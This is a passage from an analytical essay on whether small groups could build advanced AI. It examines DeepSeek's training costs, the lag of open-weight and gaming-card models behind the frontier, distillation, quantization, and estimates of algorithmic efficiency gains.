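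Even if a small group finds the algorithm, any large laboratory that learns of it could run it on far more hardware. If one gaming card can run one AI as capable as von Neumann, a cluster of 200,000 H100s can run at least 200,000 of them. Byrnes replies that the danger depends on what the small group's AI can do, and that a few such minds might be enough to design a pandemic even if a laboratory elsewhere had thousands. That is a fair answer about danger, but it is weaker support for the claim that a small group could build superintelligence, because Byrnes himself pictures superintelligence as a million enlarged and sped-up von Neumanns working together. One card would supply a single mind at human speed, and the group, or its AI, would still have to get hold of the other chips.

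## DeepSeek and what a small budget bought

Nobody can test Byrnes's estimate until somebody finds the algorithm. It is easier to measure how far a modest budget goes with existing methods, and the usual example is DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou. In December 2024 it published DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model about as capable as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, combined results from four tests into a single score, where 100 means the best result on all four. V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o scored 95.5. DeepSeek said training V3 cost $5.6 million.

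### How DeepSeek arrived at $5.6 million

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), or a little under eight weeks on the whole cluster. Training the model to handle longer passages took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and the later stages of training took 5,000. DeepSeek estimated the cost of all 2.788 million GPU-hours at $5.576 million, using an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

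V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It processed 14.8 trillion tokens in pretraining, so the usual formula gives

C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives 250 billion FLOP per token instead of 222 billion, because it includes the computation that relates each token to earlier ones. This would raise the total to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

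DeepSeek's figure of 2.664 million GPU-hours is plausible because it implies a chip speed that a competent team can reach. To do 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that many GPU-hours, each chip had to perform about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. That is 35% of the H800's peak in 16-bit arithmetic and 17% of its peak in 8-bit arithmetic, which DeepSeek mostly used.

DeepSeek-V3 took about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so DeepSeek caught up with it using between a third and a fifteenth of the compute. But an eight-H100 server would still take 33 years to pretrain V3, and a single RTX 4090 would take about 1,600 years.

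### Where the savings came from

The largest saving came from a design called mixture of experts. Most of V3's layers contain 257 small networks, called experts. One of them processes every token. The model calculates how well each of the other 256 suits the token, sends the token to the best eight, and adds up their outputs. The remaining 248 do no work on that token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, meaning it uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. By Zhao and colleagues' count, training it takes 2,448 billion FLOP per token, ten times as much as V3. V3 still did better in DeepSeek's tests.

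This design is harder to train efficiently. If most tokens go to a few popular experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers used to discourage uneven use by adding a penalty to the loss, but too large a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bonus that affects only which experts the model chooses, and after every training step the program lowered it for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones. The experts also sit on different servers, and sending tokens between them would have taken about as long as the arithmetic. To reduce the delays from the H800's slow connections, DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to four servers and wrote a schedule that moved one batch of data while the chips worked on another.

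A mixture of experts saves arithmetic but not storage, because the machine must still hold every parameter. At one byte each, V3's parameters need 671 gigabytes, slightly more than the memory of eight H100s. Slower memory is much cheaper, and Zhao and colleagues report that a server costing about $10,000, with one consumer graphics card, can run the full model at nearly 20 tokens a second. A hobbyist could buy a machine that runs V3 for about a five-hundredth of what DeepSeek's final training run cost.

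The second saving is in the memory a model needs while it writes. A language model stores a set of numbers for every earlier token in every layer, so that it can relate each new token to the earlier ones without repeating old calculations. V3 would normally store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer, but DeepSeek trained it to compress them into 576, from which it can calculate what it needs. With 61 layers and two bytes per number, that comes to 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For a passage of 128,000 tokens, V3 needs 9 gigabytes and Llama needs 66. The compression makes little difference in pretraining, but it makes long answers much cheaper to generate, both for customers and in reinforcement learning.

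DeepSeek also did most of V3's training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. In theory this doubles the speed, and it halves the memory for numbers stored that way. But an 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so programs rescale each block of numbers to fit the available range. A single very large number can then push all the others in its block towards zero. DeepSeek used much smaller blocks, so that an extreme value affected fewer other numbers, and kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

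### The reasoning model

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it had made by training the pretrained V3 further in reasoning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature*. They first trained a version called R1-Zero on problems with checkable answers, rewarding it only for getting the final answer right and showing it no human reasoning. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its answers were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek then trained R1 in several stages, using examples of readable reasoning and a wider range of tasks.

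This took much less compute than pretraining. The preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists 198 hours on 512 H800 GPUs for R1-Zero, 80 hours on the same chips for R1, and 5,000 GPU-hours to prepare training examples. The total is about 147,000 GPU-hours, around 5% of what V3 took. At $2 an hour, that comes to $294,000, the figure Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* cites from the supplement to the *Nature* article.

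Some costs are missing from both totals. DeepSeek first tried the method on a model with 30 billion parameters, using older A100 chips, and the 147,000 hours do not include those trials. V3's later training, priced at $10,000, used reasoning examples from an R1-type model that DeepSeek had to train first.

### What the price leaves out

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the $5.576 million excludes earlier research and experiments. In one of those experiments, DeepSeek checked that 8-bit training was safe by training two smaller models for about a trillion tokens each and comparing them with 16-bit versions. The larger model was about the size of V3's predecessor, which took 155 billion FLOP per token. Training it in both precisions would have taken about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly a tenth of V3's pretraining compute. An eight-H100 server would take three years to run this comparison.

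The price also leaves out salaries. The *Nature* article has just under 200 authors, and if each cost the company $100,000 a year, the annual payroll would be about $20 million. DeepSeek's $2 an hour is also an assumed rent. Buying 2,048 H800s would take 256 eight-chip servers, which would cost $50 million to $100 million at a few hundred thousand dollars each. Outside estimates of V3's full cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

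OpenAI's 2024 accounts give a better idea of how much research costs. Documents that OpenAI showed to investors listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. The company was spreading its research costs over several years, so Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread and doubled the research figure, for a total of $5 billion. Epoch estimates that the final training runs for GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the other models of that period cost about $500 million, most of it probably for GPT-4.5. The other 90% went to experiments, generating training data, models that OpenAI never released, and other research.

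Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found the same pattern at two much smaller companies that had published their accounts to sell shares.

| Company | Spending on research and training compute | Share spent on final runs | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |
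| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |

These are shares of spending. The shares of FLOP are probably less lopsided, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. If DeepSeek divided its spending similarly, its total compute spending on V3 and R1 would be $25 million to $60 million. The other models DeepSeek trained in the same period would add to that.

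Followers should need fewer experiments than the leader, so Denain and Wu expected them to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction and Z.ai does not, but three companies are too few to settle it. The amounts in the last column differ much more than the shares. OpenAI spent 24 times as much as Z.ai outside its final runs, and about 41 times as much as MiniMax. Much of that difference may reflect the cost of being first to find out what works.

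### Few people or few chips

DeepSeek was small only compared with its rivals. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, which is 20 to 50 times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3. But DeepSeek still had more than a few dozen people and a cluster far beyond ordinary hardware.

A group can have few people and still use a great deal of compute. Thirty skilled engineers with $6 million could rent 2,000 chips for two months and try to repeat V3's final run. They would have DeepSeek's published method, but much of the saving depended on careful low-level programming that they would have to copy or redo. Their rented cluster would still be visible to anyone monitoring large data centres. A group with few chips could not attempt the run, however talented its members were.

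Even adapting a finished model of this kind takes many chips. A Huawei-led team used about 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to further train a 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek model, as James reported in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (2026).

### The models of 2026

That model was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which DeepSeek released in 2026 with a smaller version, V4-Flash. V4.1-Flash followed in September. The table covers pretraining only. Its figures come from applying the usual formula to the model sizes and token counts in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), and the last column assumes 40% utilisation.

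| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Training tokens | Pretraining FLOP | One eight-H100 server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33 years |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 25 years |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 97 years |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 43 years |

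At V3's cost per operation, pretraining V4-Pro would have cost about $16 million. The smaller models show how quickly the compute needed for a given ability falls. In DeepSeek's own tests, the pretrained V4-Flash beat V3.2, an improved version of V3, on most measures, though it took less pretraining compute than the original V3. A few months later, the pretrained V4.1-Flash roughly equalled V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and programming with less than half the compute. DeepSeek partly credits better training data. DeepSeek also cut the main part of the memory for earlier tokens to 890 bytes per token, about an eightieth of V3's.

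V4-Pro's 10²⁵ FLOP is also fairly close to the frontier, at about a tenth of the ceiling for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, although that ceiling also covers reinforcement learning. The difference in total resources is probably much larger. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI was on track to spend about $9 billion on research and training compute in 2025. The company has committed about $50 billion to compute of all kinds in 2026.

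DeepSeek wants to scale up too. The Information reported in September that it was training a model with 2 trillion parameters and planned one with 8 trillion, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026), a Chinese news article. But Shan and Patel (2026) write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek cannot buy all the compute it needs. They expect it to rely mainly on Huawei's chips by 2027 or 2028. DeepSeek would use more compute if it could get it, so its small training runs are weak evidence that a laboratory does best with little compute.

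Moonshot, another Chinese company, makes the Kimi models. Its Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion parameters, according to the news site ifeng (凤凰网), but parameter count alone doesn't determine how much compute a model's training used.

### How far behind the followers are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since the public release of the first closed model that scored at least as high on a combined index. By this measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind an Anthropic model when its parameters were published on 4 November 2026, compared with 130 days for R1 at its release. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

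Other measurements give similar or longer lags. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed by four months on average in Epoch AI's index, compared with three months in an earlier Epoch AI estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures tasks by how long a person would need to complete them, and finds that open models can complete tasks of the same length about 4.4 months later. DeepSeek estimated that its V4-Pro was 3 to 6 months behind in reasoning.

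*How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 tests, reports the widest gap. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train for public tests and public questions can leak into training data. The analysis also found that the gap was smallest around R1's release and had widened since, which conflicts with Raschka's figures for R1 and Kimi.

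All these methods compare release dates. As Raschka points out, the leading laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. If so, the gap between release dates understates how far behind the followers are.

The lag also depends on how much access the Chinese laboratories have to the leaders' models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models, and has described smaller campaigns by DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to Denain and Wu. It is unknown how far the Chinese laboratories would fall behind without such access. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that the leaders could pull away by continually training their models on feedback from their own users. A follower can copy a published method, but would need its own large user base to get the same feedback.

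## Small models that run on home computers

DeepSeek's models are too large for a gaming card's memory, but many other models fit. People cite two kinds of small models as evidence that AI doesn't need large clusters. Puzzle solvers have a few million parameters, and researchers train them from scratch for one narrow task. Small general models have a few billion to about 30 billion parameters and can hold a conversation, write programs and answer exam questions, but they often get much of that ability from larger models.

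### Refining an answer in repeated passes

The best-known puzzle solvers owe their reputation to their scores on ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and an unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver gets two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025, with harder puzzles that combine several rules.

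A language model does a fixed amount of work per token because every token passes through the same number of layers. It handles harder problems by writing out its reasoning, but one wrong step can ruin the answer. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents HRM, a model with only 27 million parameters that instead reasons by repeatedly running two small networks on their own internal numbers.

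HRM's two networks update at different rates. The faster one updates its numbers twice, using the puzzle and the slower one's latest numbers, and then the slower one updates once using the result. After two of these cycles, HRM produces a complete answer grid. It repeats this process for up to 16 rounds, starting each new round from the numbers the previous one ended with. In training, the program compares the answer with the correct one after every round and adjusts the parameters, so the networks learn to improve whatever draft they start from.

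Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, got better results from a simpler design, the Tiny Recursive Model or TRM, which has 7 million parameters. It uses a single network f with two layers, and it stores the question x, the current answer y and some working notes z, which are numbers with no fixed meaning. Each cycle consists of these steps:

z ← f(x, y, z), six times

y ← f(y, z), once

With three cycles per round and up to 16 rounds, TRM runs its two-layer network up to 336 times, for as many successive steps as a 672-layer network. Adding layers to the network itself lowered its accuracy. On very hard sudokus, with 1,000 training examples, the two-layer version solved 87.4% of the test puzzles, while a four-layer version with half as many repetitions solved 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that a larger network memorises so few examples instead of learning from them, but has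 no theory of why repetition helps so much.

TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40.3% and 5.0% for HRM. Training TRM for these puzzles took about three days on four H100s, which would cost around $600 at $2 per GPU-hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed for its own chips. The same training would take about ten weeks on one RTX 4090, if it fit in the card's memory.

*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that TRM and models like it take more computing to run than their size suggests. TRM uses its 7 million parameters 336 times, which takes as much arithmetic as using 2.4 billion parameters once. It also solves about 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, with the colours swapped or the grid rotated, and chooses the most common answer. Even so, a gaming card could do the arithmetic for one puzzle in about a minute.

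### Which parts of HRM mattered

HRM's earlier scores came from public puzzles. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, also checked HRM on puzzles it keeps off the internet and reported the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI-1 run, including training, took a little over nine hours and cost $148.50.

ARC Prize also ran an ablation study, removing or replacing one part of the system at a time. Wang and colleagues had attributed the system's performance to its pairing of a fast and a slow network, an idea they took from the brain. When ARC Prize replaced both networks with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score dropped by only about five points. The rounds of refinement mattered much more. Allowing a second round raised the score by 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled it. Most of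 the benefit came during training. A model trained with 16 rounds scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single round, even when both had only one round to answer.

HRM trained on the worked examples from the 400 test puzzles, though not the test answers, and on examples from 560 other puzzles. When ARC Prize left out the other 560, HRM still scored 31%, down from 41%, so it had learned rather little that carried over from one puzzle to another. ARC Prize's explanation is that training stores a small program for each test puzzle in the model's parameters.

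When HRM answers a puzzle, it receives only the new grid and a label that identifies the puzzle, not the worked examples. It must have learned in training what to do for that label, so it cannot attempt a puzzle that was missing from its training. TRM has the same weakness. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that TRM's score fell to zero when the researchers replaced the label, and that voting over 1,000 altered copies accounted for nearly 11 points of its normal score.

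### Puzzle scores and general ability

In 2025 these tiny models beat most of the large language models Jolicoeur-Martineau compared them with, although Grok 4 scored 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1. General models have since scored far higher. The 2026 scores below come from ARC Prize's list of results.

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM (2025), private puzzles | 27 million | 32% | 2% |
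| TRM (2025), public puzzles | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (August 2026) | 27 billion | 87.5% | 42.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | not public | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| GPT-6.2 (November 2026) | not public | 98.5% | 95.8% |

Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight general model from Alibaba, is small enough to run on a gaming graphics card. It does much better on these puzzles than the specialized models of 2025 that also run on home computers.

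People who are good at such puzzles are usually good at many other things, so the puzzles work as an intelligence test for people. A high score doesn't show the same breadth in a program trained only on the puzzles. HRM and TRM have no knowledge of language or facts about the world, and they would need a redesign to attempt ARC-AGI-3, the newest test in the series. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the AI has to explore an unfamiliar environment, work out how it behaves, choose a goal and plan how to reach it. GPT-6.2 scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

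TRM is better evidence about whether small groups can discover new methods. One author, using four data-centre chips, found a simpler and better method, and the paper won first place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards. Larger developers are trying similar designs in general models. In November 2026 the American company Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, describes it as a looped transformer, meaning that it reuses its layers. The model scored 49.3% on ARC-AGI-2.

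### How small general models learn from large ones

Distillation starts with a large "teacher" model and a small "student". In ordinary pretraining, each position in a text teaches the student only which token actually came next. A teacher can supply a probability for every possible token at that position. After "she poured the tea into a", the text may continue with "cup", but the teacher might give 60% to "cup", 20% to "mug" and almost nothing to "cloud". The student learns from all of these at once by minimising

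−Σ p(v) ln q(v)

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. If the teacher put all its probability on the token that actually came next, this would be the ordinary pretraining loss.

Companies that sell access to closed models usually return only text. An outsider can still ask such a model many questions and train a smaller model to predict its answers. Some developers also use large models to write text for pretraining.

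DeepSeek trained several smaller models on written answers from R1, a method called distillation. Figures from Epoch AI show how much this can help. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B scored 47% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, in September 2024. The version that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers scored 62% four months later. In May 2025, a distilled model with only 8 billion parameters scored 61%, slightly more than OpenAI's o1-mini at its release eight months earlier. But distillation gives the smaller model no examples of anything the larger one cannot do, so a group that relies on it alone will stay behind the developers of the larger models.

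### Fitting 30 billion parameters on a gaming card

Developers usually publish parameters as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each. A model with 30 billion parameters therefore needs 60 gigabytes of memory, far more than the 24 gigabytes on an RTX 4090. Storing each parameter in 8 bits reduces this to 30 gigabytes, and using 4 bits reduces it to 15.

Four bits can represent only 16 values, so conversion programs rescale the parameters in small blocks, much as DeepSeek did with 8-bit numbers, and store each block's scale factor. The rounding makes the model slightly worse. Epoch AI uses an average of 0.54 bytes per parameter, including the scale factors, which gives 16.2 gigabytes for 30 billion parameters.

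The card also has to hold the numbers that the model stores for earlier tokens, plus some working space. Epoch AI calculates in gibibytes (GiB), which are about 7% larger than gigabytes, and assumes a passage of 8,000 tokens:

15.1 (parameters) + 6.6 (earlier tokens) + 2.0 (working space) = 23.7 GiB

Epoch AI puts the card's capacity at 22.4 GiB, so the model doesn't quite fit. A user could make it fit by shortening the 8,000-token passage by a fifth. With the full passage, the card can run a model of at most about 27 billion parameters. The newer RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes, can run one of up to about 40 billion.

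Long reasoning lowers that limit. Epoch AI notes that some reasoning models write 20,000 tokens per answer, and that the stored numbers for those tokens would take up 15 GiB. That would leave an RTX 4090 room for only about 11 billion parameters. Compressing the stored numbers, as DeepSeek does, would solve most of the problem, since 20,000 tokens need only 1.4 gigabytes at V3's 70 kilobytes per token.

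Speed is also a limit, because the card must read all the parameters from memory for every token it writes. An RTX 4090 reads about a terabyte a second, so a 27-billion-parameter model in 4-bit form can write at most about 70 tokens a second when it works on one answer at a time. That is faster than people read, but slow for long tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* reports that the model wrote 128 million tokens to complete the firm's set of tests, which would take a single gaming card three weeks at 70 tokens a second.

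### How long the frontier takes to reach a gaming card

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models that could run on a gaming card performed as well as the world's best models had 6 to 12 months earlier. It listed the leading open models that would fit on the best gaming card of the time, fitted one straight line to their record scores over time and another to the record scores of all models, and measured the average gap between the lines.

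| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (several tests combined) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (votes by users comparing two answers) | 12.4 months |

For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%. The lag was longest when users judged the answers. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, which would make the real lag somewhat longer than the measured one. The scores probably also come from versions with more than 4 bits per parameter, which would slightly overstate the small models' performance.

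Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, *Open-weight models*, had no newer estimate for gaming cards in late November 2026, but later scores suggest that the lag has not grown. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, noted in August that Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and one point below a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) had identified GPT-5.4 as the first closed model to reach 51. Qwen3.8-27B came out about five months after GPT-5.4, which is roughly the lag if the index did not change over the summer. The largest open-weight models trailed by about four months, so shrinking a model to fit a gaming card seems to have added little to the lag on this measure.

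Qwen3.8-27B compares less well on ARC-AGI-2, where its score of 42.4% is 17 points below GPT-5.6 Luna and 19 points below the DeepSeek model, although all three have nearly the same index score. This fits Epoch AI's warning about tuning for tests. It could also mean that small models fall further behind on unfamiliar problems than on the kinds of questions that make up most of the index.

### Training on a small budget

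Some small groups have trained models of their own. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) describes VibeThinker-1.5B, which cost its developers less than $8,000 to make. It beat DeepSeek-R1, a model more than 400 times its size, on the 2025 edition of the AIME mathematics competition. The developers first trained it to produce many different solutions to each problem, then used reinforcement learning to favour the ones that worked. The variety was important because reinforcement learning works by comparing different attempts.

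The $8,000 covers only this later training, since the developers started from a model that Alibaba had already pretrained. A small group could easily repeat the later training, because at $2 per GPU-hour, $8,000 would pay for about 4,000 hours on one chip, or three weeks on an eight-chip server.

The same approach works less well for factual knowledge. *VibeThinker-3B* (2026) reports that a successor with 3 billion parameters rivals leading models on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. It scored 70.2 on a test that depends heavily on knowledge, or 72.9 with an extra technique during answering, and clearly trailed the strongest large models both times. A small model can store fewer facts, though it could look some up with a search engine.

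*MegaTrain* (2026) presents a way to train much bigger models on a single data-centre chip. Training needs far more memory than running because, for each parameter, the program also stores the latest correction and usually two running averages of past corrections. At four bytes for each of these four numbers, a model with 100 billion parameters needs 1.6 terabytes, the memory of 20 H100s. MegaTrain keeps all these numbers in the computer's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than the chip's. It sends the parameters to the chip one layer at a time and loads the next layer while the chip works on the current one, so the chip never holds the whole model.

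This removes the memory problem but does not make the arithmetic faster. Training a model with 100 billion parameters takes 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so an H100 at 40% utilisation could process at most about 670 tokens a second, even if moving the parameters caused no delay. At that speed, adapting an existing model with 100 million tokens of new text would take just under two days. Pretraining one from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, the usual 20 per parameter, would take 95 years. MegaTrain thus lets a small group modify large open-weight models, but pretraining one would still take far too long.

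### Following the frontier at a distance

If the lag stays under a year, people with a gaming graphics card will be able to run models at any given level of ability soon after the leading laboratories release models at that level. They will not reach a new level first this way, because both the small models and the methods for making them depend on work others did on large clusters.

When the frontier is moving quickly, a lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and in September GPT-6 scored 99.95%. Part of that jump may reflect the software around the model, since ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a simpler setup. But a group five months behind in September would have had a model that could do almost none of the test.

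The pattern may not continue up to superintelligence. It has depended on companies publishing strong open-weight models and on closed models being available to copy from, and either could stop. Most of the gain came from fitting more ability into the same number of parameters, and nobody knows how far that can go. Gaming cards have contributed little, since their memory grew by only a third between the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090. Byrnes's estimate of 10 to 100 gigabytes for the brain suggests that human-level ability may fit in one card's memory or slightly more, but it doesn't show how to get there by shrinking language models.

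The lag also weakens laws that use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2025 California law sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶. A model with 27 billion parameters stays below the European threshold unless it trains on more than 60 trillion tokens, yet it may match a model that exceeded the threshold a year earlier. Its training compute also excludes the compute used to train its teacher model. These thresholds work best as an early warning, because they can draw attention to a new ability while it still requires a large training run, some months before it spreads to home computers. Even their value as a warning is no longer certain, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below California's threshold.

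## What has made training cheaper: scale, data and new algorithms

Legal thresholds set in FLOP go out of date because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. A small group gains as much from these savings as a large laboratory if they are equally large at every scale, but if they grow with the amount of compute, most of the benefit goes to whoever already has the most chips.

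### How fast training gets cheaper

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the best-known early estimate. It used results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on Wikipedia articles or newspaper text. Its model extends Hoffmann and colleagues' formula by assuming that better methods make each parameter and each token count for more by a fixed percentage each year. The best-fitting rates implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction each year, or about 22,000-fold over the period. Growth in compute still contributed more to the improvement than better methods did.

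Epoch AI reviewed this and several later studies of pretraining. Their central estimates range from 3 to 20 times a year, with error ranges running from about 1.1 to 300. Epoch's own best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. This figure is a judgement, and it is meant to cover the later stages of training as well.

Comparing individual models sometimes gives a sensible estimate of how fast training efficiency improves, but it can also give an absurd one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does much better on MMLU, which implies a gain of two to five times a year. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the gain over a year would be 5¹², or about 240 million times.

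Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) raised a more basic objection to the 2024 study. The study's formula assumes that all laboratories in a given year have equally good methods, but their methods differ, and this may affect how much text they choose to train on. If laboratories with better methods train on more text, the formula attributes some of the methods' effect to the text and underestimates software progress. If better methods lead laboratories to use less text, it overestimates progress. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when method quality and amount of text had a moderate positive correlation, and 93% when the correlation was equally strong but negative.

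Nobody knows the size or direction of the real error. In controlled experiments that keep the method fixed, the exponent β for text is about 0.37, while the 2024 study's fit gives about 0.04. The study divides by this exponent to estimate the rate of progress, so its estimate could be nine times too high. If that applied to the headline result, the halving time would be six years instead of eight months. Whitfill presents this only as a rough first calculation, because the exponents could differ for other reasons, including the range of model sizes in the data.

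A rate of tenfold a year also seems too high given the visible changes in the models. At that rate, DeepSeek's V3, released almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, should be about a million times more efficient. Yet both are transformers, and a change such as mixture of experts explains far less than a factor of a million. Epoch AI suggests that a few changes save more as compute grows, and that much of the rest comes from better training data.

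### Savings that grow with compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how much compute individual techniques save. They took a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, swapped one newer part at a time for an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer technique | What it replaced | Compute saved |
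|---|---|---|
| AdamW, which adapts the size of each parameter's adjustment | SGD, which uses one step size for all parameters | 1.87× |
| Rescaling the numbers before they enter each part of a layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
| Marking a token's position by rotating its numbers | Adding a fixed wave pattern to them | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a formula used inside each layer | GeLU, a simpler formula | 1.17× |
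| A newer schedule for shrinking the training steps | Older schedules | Less than 1.05× |

Even these modest savings can't be multiplied together to get their combined effect. When the researchers restored older versions of everything in the table except AdamW, the model needed 1.33 times the compute, not the 3.43 times that the separate results suggested. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't suit each other. Together with published results on other techniques, their tests explained less than a 100-fold gain out of the estimated 22,000-fold.

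They attributed most of the rest to the change from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) was a standard design for language models before 2017. It processes one token at a time and compresses what it has read into a fixed-size summary. A transformer can access each earlier token directly.

Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformer. To match a transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute. To match one trained with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, it needed 26 times as much. The losses follow two curves, where 1.9 is the loss that no model can avoid:

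Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The transformer's loss curve falls faster, so its advantage grows with compute. Setting the two losses equal shows that each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. Extrapolating the curves to 10²³ FLOP gives an advantage of about 8,000 times.

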